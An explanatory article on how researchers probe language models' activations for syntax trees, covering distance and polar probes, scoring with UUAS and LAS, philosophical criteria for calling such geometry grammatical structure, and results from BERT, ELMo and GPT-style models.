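# Polar and other geometric representations of syntax in large language models, and what would make them grammatical structure

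## Syntax trees, word vectors and probes

A language model is a program that predicts words from the text around them. It represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Since 2019, researchers have found that the arrangement of a sentence's points mirrors its grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found a projection of these points in which grammatically linked words lie close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added direction. In their "polar" account, the distance between two words shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows the kind of link.

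Both accounts compare a tree that a linguist draws for a sentence with a set of points that a computer calculates for the same sentence.

### Dependency trees

A dependency tree describes a sentence as a set of labelled links between words. Each link runs from a head to a dependent, a word that modifies or completes the head, and its label names the grammatical relation. In "The cat chases the mouse", the verb is the root, the one word without a head. "Cat" depends on the verb as its subject and "mouse" as its object, and each "the" depends on its noun as a determiner (the vertical lines below).

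```
The cat chases the mouse            The mouse chases the cat

        chases                              chases
subject /    \ object               subject /    \ object
      cat    mouse                      mouse    cat
       |       |                          |       |
      The     the                        The     the
```

The two sentences contain the same words, and in both the verb is linked to "cat" and "mouse". Only the labels on those links differ, so without the labels the trees are identical and don't show who chases whom.

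*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives three rules for a dependency tree. It has a single root, every other word has exactly one head, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word. A tree of *n* words therefore has *n* − 1 links. Each link has a label from a fixed list. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates text in more than 100 languages, uses 37 labels, including *nsubj* for a subject, *obj* for an object and *det* for a determiner.

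Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words. Linear distance is how far apart they are in the sentence. "Cat" and "mouse" are three words apart but only two links apart, and in longer sentences the two measures can differ much more. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language companion to the 2019 paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was", yet four links separate them. "Chef" is six words before "was" and links directly to it, which fits the meaning, since it was the chef who was out of food, not the store.

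These counts depend partly on convention. The count of four is correct only if "store" attaches to "to" and "to" attaches to "ran". Universal Dependencies attaches "store" directly to "ran" and treats "to" as a dependent of "store", which brings "store" one link closer to "chef". Hewitt and Manning call some such decisions "somewhat arbitrary". Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, point out that Universal Dependencies is an annotation standard, not a generative grammar (a system of rules that derives the sentences of a language). Even if a model's vectors matched these trees perfectly, they would match only one of several careful descriptions of English.

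Phrase-structure trees, a rival description, record how words group into phrases. In "the cat chases the mouse", "the mouse" is a noun phrase, "chases the mouse" is a verb phrase, and the verb phrase combines with "the cat" to form the sentence. Such a tree has nodes for phrases as well as words. In a dependency tree every node is a word, and since the model has a vector for every word, one can compare the tree with the vectors one pair of words at a time.

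### Activations and layers

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Transformers, the standard design for language models, usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the same textbook's chapter on them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer takes a token's current vector and adds to it. Part of what it adds comes from attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation there.

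At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "cat" is the same in every sentence, apart from information about its position. Higher up, it also depends on the words around it. In BERT, a 2018 model used in much of this research, those are the words to the left and right. In models that generate text, such as Llama and Mistral, they are only the words to the left, so the activation for "cat" in "The cat chases the mouse" contains no information from "chases". Any trace of the link between the two words has to appear at "chases" or later.

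A tree has one node per word, but a long or rare word may occupy several tokens, so researchers usually average the activations of those tokens. Treebank annotators also split some ordinary words, counting "don't" as two.

Probing requires direct access to activations, so researchers use models they can download. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the versions of Llama 2 and Mistral in the polar study have 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. Chen and Chin tested thirteen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (August 2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, still used the smaller BERT-base as their main model and checked their results on four others, the largest with 6 billion parameters. All of these models are small, old or both compared with the leading models of late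 2026.

### Linear maps, distance and direction

An activation in BERT-base has 768 numbers, which the model uses for word meaning, position and much else. If syntax is there too, it probably takes up only part of the 768-dimensional space. Researchers look for that part with a linear map, which turns a vector *h* into a new vector *Bh*. *B* is a matrix, a table of fixed weights, and each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but cannot bend it. When the output has fewer dimensions than the input, say 64 instead of 768, the map sends some directions to zero. The remaining directions form a subspace.

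An invented example with three numbers per word shows what this can achieve. The map simply drops the third number.

| Word | Activation | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| chases | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| mouse | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1) |

The squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Before the map, "cat" and "mouse" are the closest pair, at 2, while each lies 26 from "chases". The third number might mark nouns, and it swamps everything else. After the map, "cat" and "mouse" each lie 1 from "chases" and 2 from each other, exactly the tree distances. (Without the squaring, "cat" and "mouse" would be about 1.41 apart, which is why the example, like the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning, uses squared distances.)

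Directions need a measure of their own. Subtracting the point for "chases" from the point for "cat" gives an arrow from verb to subject, here (1, 0). The arrow from verb to object is (0, 1). Cosine similarity compares two arrows *x* and *y* by angle and disregards their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. It is 0 for the subject and object arrows, and 1 for the subject arrow (1, 0) and a longer subject arrow from another sentence, say (2, 0). Reversing one arrow, so that it runs from dependent to head, flips the sign, which means direction can also mark which word is the head.

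If "cat" and "mouse" trade places in the plane, as they might for "The mouse chases the cat", all three distances stay the same and only the directions of the arrows change. The polar probe tests for direction as well as distance.

### Probes and treebanks

Nobody knows in advance the right map from activations to syntax trees, so researchers train a probe, a second, much smaller model that learns to read a property off a language model's activations. They run the language model on sentences that already have trees, store the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until its output is as close to the trees as it can get. The language model's weights stay frozen. Training a probe takes little compute. Chen and Chin fitted and evaluated a separate probe for each layer of their thirteen models in under two hours on a single graphics processor.

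The trees come from treebanks, collections of sentences with annotated syntax. Two of them recur in this literature.

The English Web Treebank contains 254,820 words of informal writing in 16,622 sentences from weblogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and Yahoo! answers, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT*. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *English Web Treebank* (2012) supplied the original syntactic annotation. A later team converted it to dependencies with software and corrected the result by hand, mostly with one annotator per sentence. For the polar study, Diego-Simón and colleagues kept 11,827 sentences for training, 1,851 for validation and 1,869 for testing, leaving out those with email or web addresses.

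The Penn Treebank is older, and probing studies use its *Wall Street Journal* articles. Its annotators drew phrase-structure trees, which software converts to dependencies. Researchers conventionally use sections 02 to 21 for training, section 22 for development and section 23 for testing. A known flaw of the conversion is that rules that pick heads out of phrase-structure trees never produce crossing links, which some sentences need. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", the link from "flight" to "late" has to cross another link. When a probe's output differs from the treebank on such a sentence, the error may be in the treebank.

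A probe with thousands of weights can fit peculiarities of its training sentences, so researchers choose the layer and other settings on the validation (or development) set and report results on test sentences that were not used to fit the probe. This guards against memorising particular sentences, but a probe that picks up a general regularity of English other than syntax can still score well, because the regularity also holds in the test set.

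### From distances to a tree and a score

For a five-word sentence, a distance probe outputs ten numbers, one for each pair of words. If the numbers were exact, the linked words would be the pairs at distance 1, and those links would give the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) describes a one-to-one correspondence between sets of tree distances and undirected trees, and notes that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree.

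Predicted distances are inexact, so researchers compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Kruskal's algorithm builds this tree by linking the closest pair of words first, then the next closest, and so on. It skips any pair that would close a loop and stops when every word is connected.

Suppose a probe gives these distances for "The cat chases the mouse": 0.9 between the first "the" and "cat", 1.0 between the second "the" and "mouse", 1.2 between "cat" and "chases", 1.5 between "chases" and the second "the", 1.7 between "chases" and "mouse", and more than 2 for all other pairs. The algorithm accepts the first four pairs and stops, because all five words are then connected. It has wrongly joined the verb to the article instead of to "mouse", which is 0.2 farther from the verb. The result is a chain that links each word only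 to its neighbours.

The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree, whatever their direction or label. The labelled attachment score (LAS) counts a link only if the head, dependent and label are all correct. The table shows scores for two possible outputs: the chain with directions and labels added, and a tree with every link in place but the subject and object swapped.

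| Word | Annotated head and label | Chain | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat, determiner | cat, determiner | cat, determiner |
| cat | chases, subject | chases, subject | chases, object |
| the | mouse, determiner | chases, object | mouse, determiner |
| mouse | chases, object | the, determiner | chases, subject |
| **UUAS** | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **LAS** | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The chain earns UUAS credit for joining "the" and "mouse" even though it makes the article the head. The swapped output has a perfect UUAS and describes the wrong event. (Details of scoring vary. Jurafsky and Martin count the root as one more relation when they score a parser, which would make both LAS figures 3 of 5, and Hewitt and Manning leave punctuation out.)

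A probe's score is meaningful only when compared with what a method without syntax would achieve on the same text. The chain here has a UUAS of 75% even though it requires no grammatical knowledge. Short sentences raise its score, but Hewitt and Manning report that it still recovers 48.9% of the links in the Penn Treebank's test section.

### Grammar or a correlate of grammar

Even a probe that scores far above the chain may not be detecting syntax. Articles come just before their nouns, subjects mostly come before their verbs, and some words often appear together. A probe could place many links correctly using activations that recorded only these patterns. In their follow-up study, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether syntactic probes identify abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical factors.

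Probes also don't show whether a model uses the structure they recover. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A model might produce "are" because its activations link the verb to "keys", or it might produce "are" by some other route while that link is present but has no effect. A probe would give the same score in both cases. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe answers only a "proxy question", whether the information is there in a form that this probe can extract. Vigneaux and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is "not yet proven" that models exploit the encoding for their own linguistic competence. Recovering a sentence's tree with a probe therefore leaves open whether the model has grammar inside it or only something that correlates with grammar.

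## What a pattern must show to count as grammatical structure

Philosophers of mind have long debated what makes an inner state represent something rather than just resemble it. Cognitive scientists have a related debate about how a system must store sentences to understand new ones. Both debates yield tests for whether the tree-like geometry inside language models counts as grammatical structure.

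### Why resemblance is cheap

Two structures correspond if their parts can be paired so that relations in the first match relations in the second. The relations can differ in kind. For example, distances between points can match numbers of links in a tree. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that such a match establishes little, because anyone free to choose the relations can find any structure in any large enough collection of things. He was answering Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know little more than how many things the world contains.

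Linear maps are less flexible than that, but they can still fit a single sentence to very different trees. In BERT-base, each word of a five-word sentence has an activation of 768 numbers. Unless one of the five activations is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any five points. Giving each link in a tree its own axis lays out the words as points whose squared distances equal the number of links between them. So one linear map reproduces the sentence's correct tree exactly, and another reproduces a nonsense tree in which every other word depends on "the".

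A structural probe avoids this because the same map is applied to every sentence, including sentences it was not fitted to. A single map has too few weights to fit thousands of sentences individually, so a good score on new sentences requires some regularity in the activations.

Even so, some of the geometry is easy to produce. Suppose the arrows from verbs to their subjects all point roughly one way, and the arrows to objects point another way, 30 degrees off. A linear map can stretch the space until the two are at right angles. It can do the same for any number of labels, as long as no label's arrow is a weighted sum of the others. The right angles in a polar probe therefore come partly from the probe itself. Arrows that line up across new sentences are harder to produce, because the activations must then contain something that subjects have in common.

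Success on new sentences rules out coincidence, but the pattern could still be a side effect of something other than grammar. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses BERT and two similar models, whose activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. The models may depend only on which words tend to occur near "turquoise" and "navy", and the resemblance to colour could arise because those word patterns mirror the relations among colours. Similarly, activations that recorded only word order and common word pairs would still resemble syntax trees to some degree.

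### Exploiting the correspondence

Philosophers who base representation on correspondence usually add that the system must exploit that correspondence. In Nicholas Shea's account, a representation has an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and takes part in internal processes that serve some task. Williams divides the question of exploitation into two.

One question is whether anything in the system responds to the internal pattern. Suppose a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some relation among the things around that person. The shades represent nothing, because no brain process responds to a neuron's colour. The other question is whether the match helps to explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote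 galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

For syntax, the pattern is a relation between activations. Williams points out that a well-known experiment on editing stored facts changed particular activations and so did not test whether the model responds to relations between them. A study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick came closer to testing this. When a model was about to output "Poland", adding a certain vector made it output "Warsaw", and the same vector made it replace other countries with their capitals. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. This is some evidence that models respond to the offset between two activations, which has a direction. Williams leaves open whether they also respond to distance. The polar account makes claims about both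 direction and distance, so it needs separate evidence for each.

An activation can also hold many patterns that no later layer uses, so finding a pattern there does not show that the model uses it. *Representation in LLMs*, an essay on the Brains philosophy blog, notes more generally that one can add dimensions to a medium without adding operations that use them.

The question about success is easier for syntax than for colour, because a model trained only on text never deals with colours but does deal with grammar, which is a property of text. Knowing which noun is the subject helps to predict whether "is" or "are" comes next, so a model could predict text better if its activations matched the syntax tree more closely.

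In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey further requires anyone who calls an inner state a representation to explain what it does *as* a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but saying that the pin represents the trigger doesn't help explain how the gun works. A map does meet the challenge, because we can't explain how a traveller reached a destination by following it without mentioning that its layout matches the terrain.

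A language model could contain many states that link a cause to an effect without representing anything. Suppose that the plural noun "keys" sets up a state that makes "are" more likely a few words later. The model needs no notion of a subject for this to happen. To call the state a representation of the subject, one would have to show that its effect depends on the noun's grammatical position. In "the cabinet with the keys", for instance, "keys" is still plural and is closer to the verb than "cabinet" is, but it should no longer make "are" more likely, because it is not the subject.

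### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions like these into experiments. It divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. It then gives three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property *Z*, such as the head of each word.

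The first criterion is information: the activations must reduce uncertainty about the property. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once one has the activation. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with a low error therefore guarantees that the information is there. This is a low bar, since the model computes its activations from the sentence, and the sentence contains at least as much information about its own tree.

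The second criterion is that the model uses the information. To test this, a researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in an expected way. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the intervention moves both to 50%, the model was using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output may be worse, but the information about number is intact.

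It is hard to change one property and leave everything else unchanged. An intervention meant to remove the number of a noun might also scramble the links between words, and a researcher would then attribute an effect of syntax to number. Harding treats the criterion as an ideal that experiments approach by degrees, for instance by training several probes for each property and comparing each intervention with random ones of the same size. Some properties may be so entangled that it is indeterminate which of them the activations represent. In English, "subject" and "noun just before the verb" could easily be entangled in this way. One remedy Harding mentions is to test on sentences where the two are different words.

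The third criterion is that the activations can misrepresent. Harding imagines a version of BERT, trained to label sentences as grammatical or not, that wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activation for "waltzes" represents the word as a verb. To check, a researcher would shift that activation towards "noun" and leave everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should now be more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

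*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a chosen task, which suits particular applications but not a general account. For syntax, misrepresentation is useful evidence whether or not it belongs in the definition. Models sometimes make a verb agree with an attractor, a nearby noun that is not the subject. If the tree in the activations is wrong only in those sentences, and correcting it corrects the verb, the tree is hard to dismiss as a by-product.

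### Parts that recombine

These criteria would apply equally well to colour or sentiment. Grammar is distinctive because it builds sentences out of reusable parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this to argue against neural networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. A traveller who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a neural network could be trained to behave systematically, but argued that nothing in its design guaranteed that it would.

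*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why vectors make this difficult. If the code for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same code. Giving each pairing of a word and a role its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, would distinguish the two sentences, but the model would have to learn each vector separately and could not encode a pairing missing from its training data. A systematic code marks subjects in a way that works for any noun.

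McCoy and colleagues test for such a code by fitting a formula, built from tensor products, that pairs words with roles. They fit it to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, and it still works when "scientist" is the subject. This is evidence that the code is systematic. It doesn't show how the language model would treat a noun that rarely appeared in its training text, because that text presumably included many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

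Fodor and Pylyshyn also stressed that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Grammar makes this possible through recursion, which places one clause inside another. A code that works only for simple clauses would miss much of what linguists mean by syntax.

### Six tests

These arguments lead to six tests. The recovery test answers Newman's objection, and the completeness test comes from the definition of a dependency tree. The abstraction and recombination tests come from Fodor and Pylyshyn, and the use and error tests follow Shea, Ramsey and Harding.

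| Test | Result that would pass | Result that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A probe finds the right links in new sentences, including those where word order and familiar word pairs suggest the wrong ones. | A method that knows only word order and word pairs does as well. |
| Completeness | The geometry shows which words are linked, which is the head and what the relation is. | The links are right, but nothing distinguishes "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". |
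| Abstraction | Subjects have the same code whatever the noun, wherever it stands, in main and embedded clauses alike. | Pronouns and full nouns need different codes, or the code changes inside a relative clause. |
| Recombination | A probe fitted without certain nouns as subjects, or without deep nesting, still works on them. | The probe works only for the combinations and depths it was fitted to. |
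| Use | Changing the code for "subject" changes verb agreement as the grammar predicts and leaves the rest of the output alone. | The output stays the same, or gets worse in every respect. |
| Error | When a model writes "the keys to the cabinet is", its activations link the verb to "cabinet", and restoring the right link restores "are". | The tree is correct while the output is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. |

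Whether a probe recovers a pattern depends partly on the probe, because a flexible enough probe can learn a pattern that the activations hardly contain. Researchers measure how much a probe can learn by itself with control tasks, in which they train the same probe on arbitrary labels.

Distance alone doesn't capture the complete grammatical structure, because it is the same in both directions and so can't show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. The shallower word of a linked pair is the head. Even together, the two probes don't label the grammatical relation between linked words.

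A representation can be partly abstract, general in some respects and limited in others. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In both, the object of "ate" comes early and leaves a gap after the verb. In Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, they found a direction in the activations that makes a model expect a gap in one construction, then tested it in others. It transferred well across the seven constructions and much less to two control tasks. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things, and it did not seem to extend across clause boundaries.

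Some dependence on particular words is compatible with grammar. People who have just met a construction reuse it more readily when the words also repeat, an effect called the lexical boost. People also have trouble with deep nesting. Most readers lose track of "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although it is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. A gradual decline with nesting would therefore not count heavily against a model, but a code that worked for one level of embedding and collapsed at two would.

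A negative result on use is harder to interpret than a positive one. The model may read the same information in a way that the probe doesn't match, in which case the intervention changes the probe's output and little else. The model may also keep a second copy of the information elsewhere. A positive result can come from a component that affects the output without representing syntax, so it is most informative when the code has already done well on abstraction. A code could also pass the first four tests and have no effect on the model.

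### Whose grammar is it?

All six tests are stated in terms of "the tree", as if each sentence had just one. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Tommi Buder-Gröndahl argues that it is unclear what researchers mean when they attribute linguists' structures to a model. Some readings of "linguistic representation" make the claim trivially true, others make it trivially false, and a useful reading between these is harder to find than one would expect.

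Buder-Gröndahl's earlier paper, *The Ambiguity of BERTology* (2023), attributes part of the problem to philosophers and linguists using "representation" differently. For philosophers, a representation is typically a state that is about something else, as a map is about a town. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, take a syntax tree to describe how a mental state is organised, not something the state is about. "BERT represents a dependency tree" could therefore mean that BERT's activations refer to a tree, or that they are organised like one. The first reading seems plainly false, since nothing in BERT's training concerns linguists' diagrams. The second is too easy to satisfy if any correspondence between activations and trees counts. Buder-Gröndahl recommends studying models in their own terms before applying theories that linguists developed for other purposes.

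The tests amount to a middle-ground proposal that a model has a tree if its activations encode the tree's distinctions and its behaviour depends on them. Nothing in the model has to refer to a tree. Someone still has to choose which tree to test for, and careful linguists disagree about that choice.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, measured how much the choice of annotation scheme matters. They compared Universal Dependencies with a variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, which more often treats function words as heads. In a clause with "has chased" and "from the room", the standard scheme makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" directly to it, while the surface scheme makes "has" the root and attaches "room" to "from", which attaches to "chased". The team fitted distance and depth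 probes to multilingual BERT and to ELMo, an older recurrent model, using treebanks in 13 languages annotated both ways, and measured the share of words that were assigned the correct head.

Both models fitted the standard scheme better on average. For BERT the advantage was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. It exceeded 10 points at the best layers in Italian and Japanese, but the surface scheme tended to fit better in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Treebank size did not explain the gap, which stayed almost the same when every treebank was cut to 3,664 sentences. The surface scheme was not harder to learn in general either, since parsers trained on the two schemes found the right head for 89.6% and 89.9% of words.

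The probe may fit Universal Dependencies better because flatter trees are easier to fit. The size of this difference in fit correlated with differences in tree shape, and Universal Dependencies trees are flatter, with an average of 4.2 links on the longest path down from the root, against 5.9 in the surface scheme. The probe's scores for the two schemes also differed by only a few points on average, so the same activations support two different analyses of a sentence almost equally well.

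The exceptions are also a reason for caution about generalising from English, the usual subject of this research. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and concluded that the models encode a nontrivial amount of syntax. They also found that the field relies too heavily on English, BERT and easy phenomena.

Researchers can compare two formalisms using sentences that only one of them distinguishes. In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, Kennedy (2025) used sentences with identical dependency trees but different structures in Minimalism, Chomsky's current framework. Minimalism builds a sentence by repeatedly combining two units. Kennedy concluded that BERT's vectors capture deep hierarchical structure that dependency trees leave out.

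*Probing Minimalist Phase Structure in LLMs* (2026) applies the same logic to questions. It holds the dependency distances fixed and varies how many phases (the stages in which Minimalism assembles a sentence) the question word has to cross. Any difference in the probe's distances then counts as structure beyond Universal Dependencies. But such a difference does not necessarily reflect Minimalist structure, because the sentences contrast finite clauses with infinitives. These differ in their words as well as their phases, and either difference could change the vectors.

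### Real structure or useful summary

Realists hold that a system can have a grammar inside it as a matter of fact, whatever notation linguists use to describe it. In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised all 100, while another has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker forgets a name, they lose all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first could lose any one sentence and keep the rest. The speakers differ in what causes their behaviour, and one can discover this difference by seeing which sentences are lost together.

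Martin Davies developed this idea into a definition of tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in this sense. Researchers can run Evans's experiment deliberately by intervening on a model's activations to disable a supposed part, then checking whether the model's processing changes for every sentence that depends on it.

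*What Do LLMs Model?* (2025) rejects the common objection that a language model only does linear algebra, because by that standard a computer only operates logic gates and human thought is only chemistry. It proposes interpreting what a transformer does through mathematical invariants, which are properties that stay the same when a system is merely redescribed. Some geometric descriptions of syntax do not meet this standard. Rotating the whole space preserves distances and angles, but a probe's map can also stretch the space, which changes both. A right angle between subjects and objects would therefore not survive every reversible linear map, although a direction shared by subjects would.

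On the deflationary view, "the model represents syntax" is only a convenient summary of what the model does. Frances Egan has defended such a view of the mind, treating talk of content as a gloss that scientists add to a computational description for their own purposes. Harding finds it compelling that current models represent linguistic properties, but leaves open that they might not. If they don't, one could still describe a model's arithmetic in full, and which outputs follow from which inputs, but no account of the steps in between in terms of nouns, subjects and links would be true.

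Realists and deflationists can still agree to test whether a tree correctly predicts the effects of new interventions in sentences unlike those used to find it. Correct predictions make the tree useful as a summary in a way that decodability alone does not. A deflationist could accept all of this evidence and still decline to call the structure real. But if the predictions hold for simple clauses and fail for nested ones, the summary has a limited range, and the realist has to give up the claim that the model contains a general grammar.

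## Distance as a code for grammatical links

A dependency tree and a set of activations both give a distance for every pair of words in a sentence. Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test whether one linear map can make the two sets of distances agree across thousands of sentences.

### The structural probe step by step

For two words with activations *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>*, the probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by the matrix *B*, and takes the squared length of the result as its estimate of the tree distance:

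$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

The weights in *B* are the probe's only learned parameters. For BERT-base, a map from 768 dimensions to 64 has 49,152 weights. The formula uses only the difference between the two activations, so anything they share cancels out, and the result is the same whichever word comes first.

Training adjusts *B* to make the estimates match the tree distances *t<sub>ij</sub>* in a treebank, by making this total error as small as possible:

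$$E(B) = \sum_s \frac{1}{n_s^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| \, \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 - t_{ij} \, \Big|$$

The inner sum adds the absolute errors over all pairs of words in a sentence *s*. Long sentences have many more pairs, and dividing by the square of *n<sub>s</sub>*, the sentence's length in words, stops them from dominating the total. In the faulty output for "The cat chases the mouse", the verb was 1.5 from the second "the" and 1.7 from "mouse". The tree distances are 2 and 1, so the errors are 0.5 and 0.7. Training would tend to push the verb away from the article and pull it towards "mouse". Once "mouse" is the nearer of the two, the minimum spanning tree contains the right link.

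The loss covers every pair of words, not only the linked ones, so each word has to lie at roughly the right distance from every other word. A good score therefore supports a claim about how the whole space is arranged. Hewitt and Manning chose this stricter test over training a classifier to decide whether two words are linked, even though they expected that a deep neural network would parse more accurately from the same activations.

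They fitted the probe to ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large on the Penn Treebank. For comparison, they used a chain linking each word to the next and three sets of vectors that should contain little or no syntax. The first set was ELMo's vectors for words out of context. The second was a weighted average of those vectors over the sentence, with the weight halving for each word of distance. The third came from passing the first set through a network like ELMo's with random weights. The correlation in the table compares the order of the estimated distances with the order of the tree distances.

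| Source of the distances | UUAS (%) | Correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Word vectors averaged with their neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Word vectors after an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

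The untrained network is the most useful comparison because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about English. Its score of 59.8% therefore measures what mixing and the probe's own training can achieve together. Its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT-large's best layer scored 22.7 points higher, and that difference must come from something the model learned, either grammar or something correlated with it.

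In all three models, scores stopped improving once the map's output had 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 or 1,024 in the activations. A separate probe estimates a word's depth in the parse tree from the squared length of *Bh*. At layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the untrained network.

The recovered trees contain mistakes that no parser would make. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt drew trees from BERT-large for sentences with more and more plural nouns between a subject and its verb. One of the errors was a link from "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together in the trees, even when the verb had the wrong number for its subject. This suggests that the probe was not just pairing a plural verb with a plural noun. However, this was an illustration with a handful of sentences,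 and the verb was included in BERT's input.

The same method works on later models. In 2026 Vigneaux and colleagues fitted 64-dimensional probes at many points inside five models. Scores peaked within the eighth of 12 layers in both BERT-base and GPT-2, where the GPT-2 probe recovered 77.6% of links in the development set. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scores peaked after only 8 of 28 layers, so the middle layers are not always the best place to look for syntax. GPT-2's layers work from a rescaled copy of each activation, and no fixed linear map can reproduce that rescaling. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore also tested the rescaled copies, and the best score was almost the same, at 77.4%.

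### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but they did not explain why it did. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical reason, showing that squared distances can reproduce any tree, which ordinary distances cannot do for most trees.

In "Today the cat chases the mouse", the words "today", "cat" and "mouse" all depend on "chases", so each should be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents. The verb must then lie halfway along a straight line between "cat" and "mouse", and also halfway between "cat" and "today". But only one point lies opposite "cat" at distance 1 from the verb, so "mouse" and "today" would both have to occupy it, which would put them 0 apart instead of 2. This is true however many dimensions the space has, and the only trees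 that fit are chains without branches.

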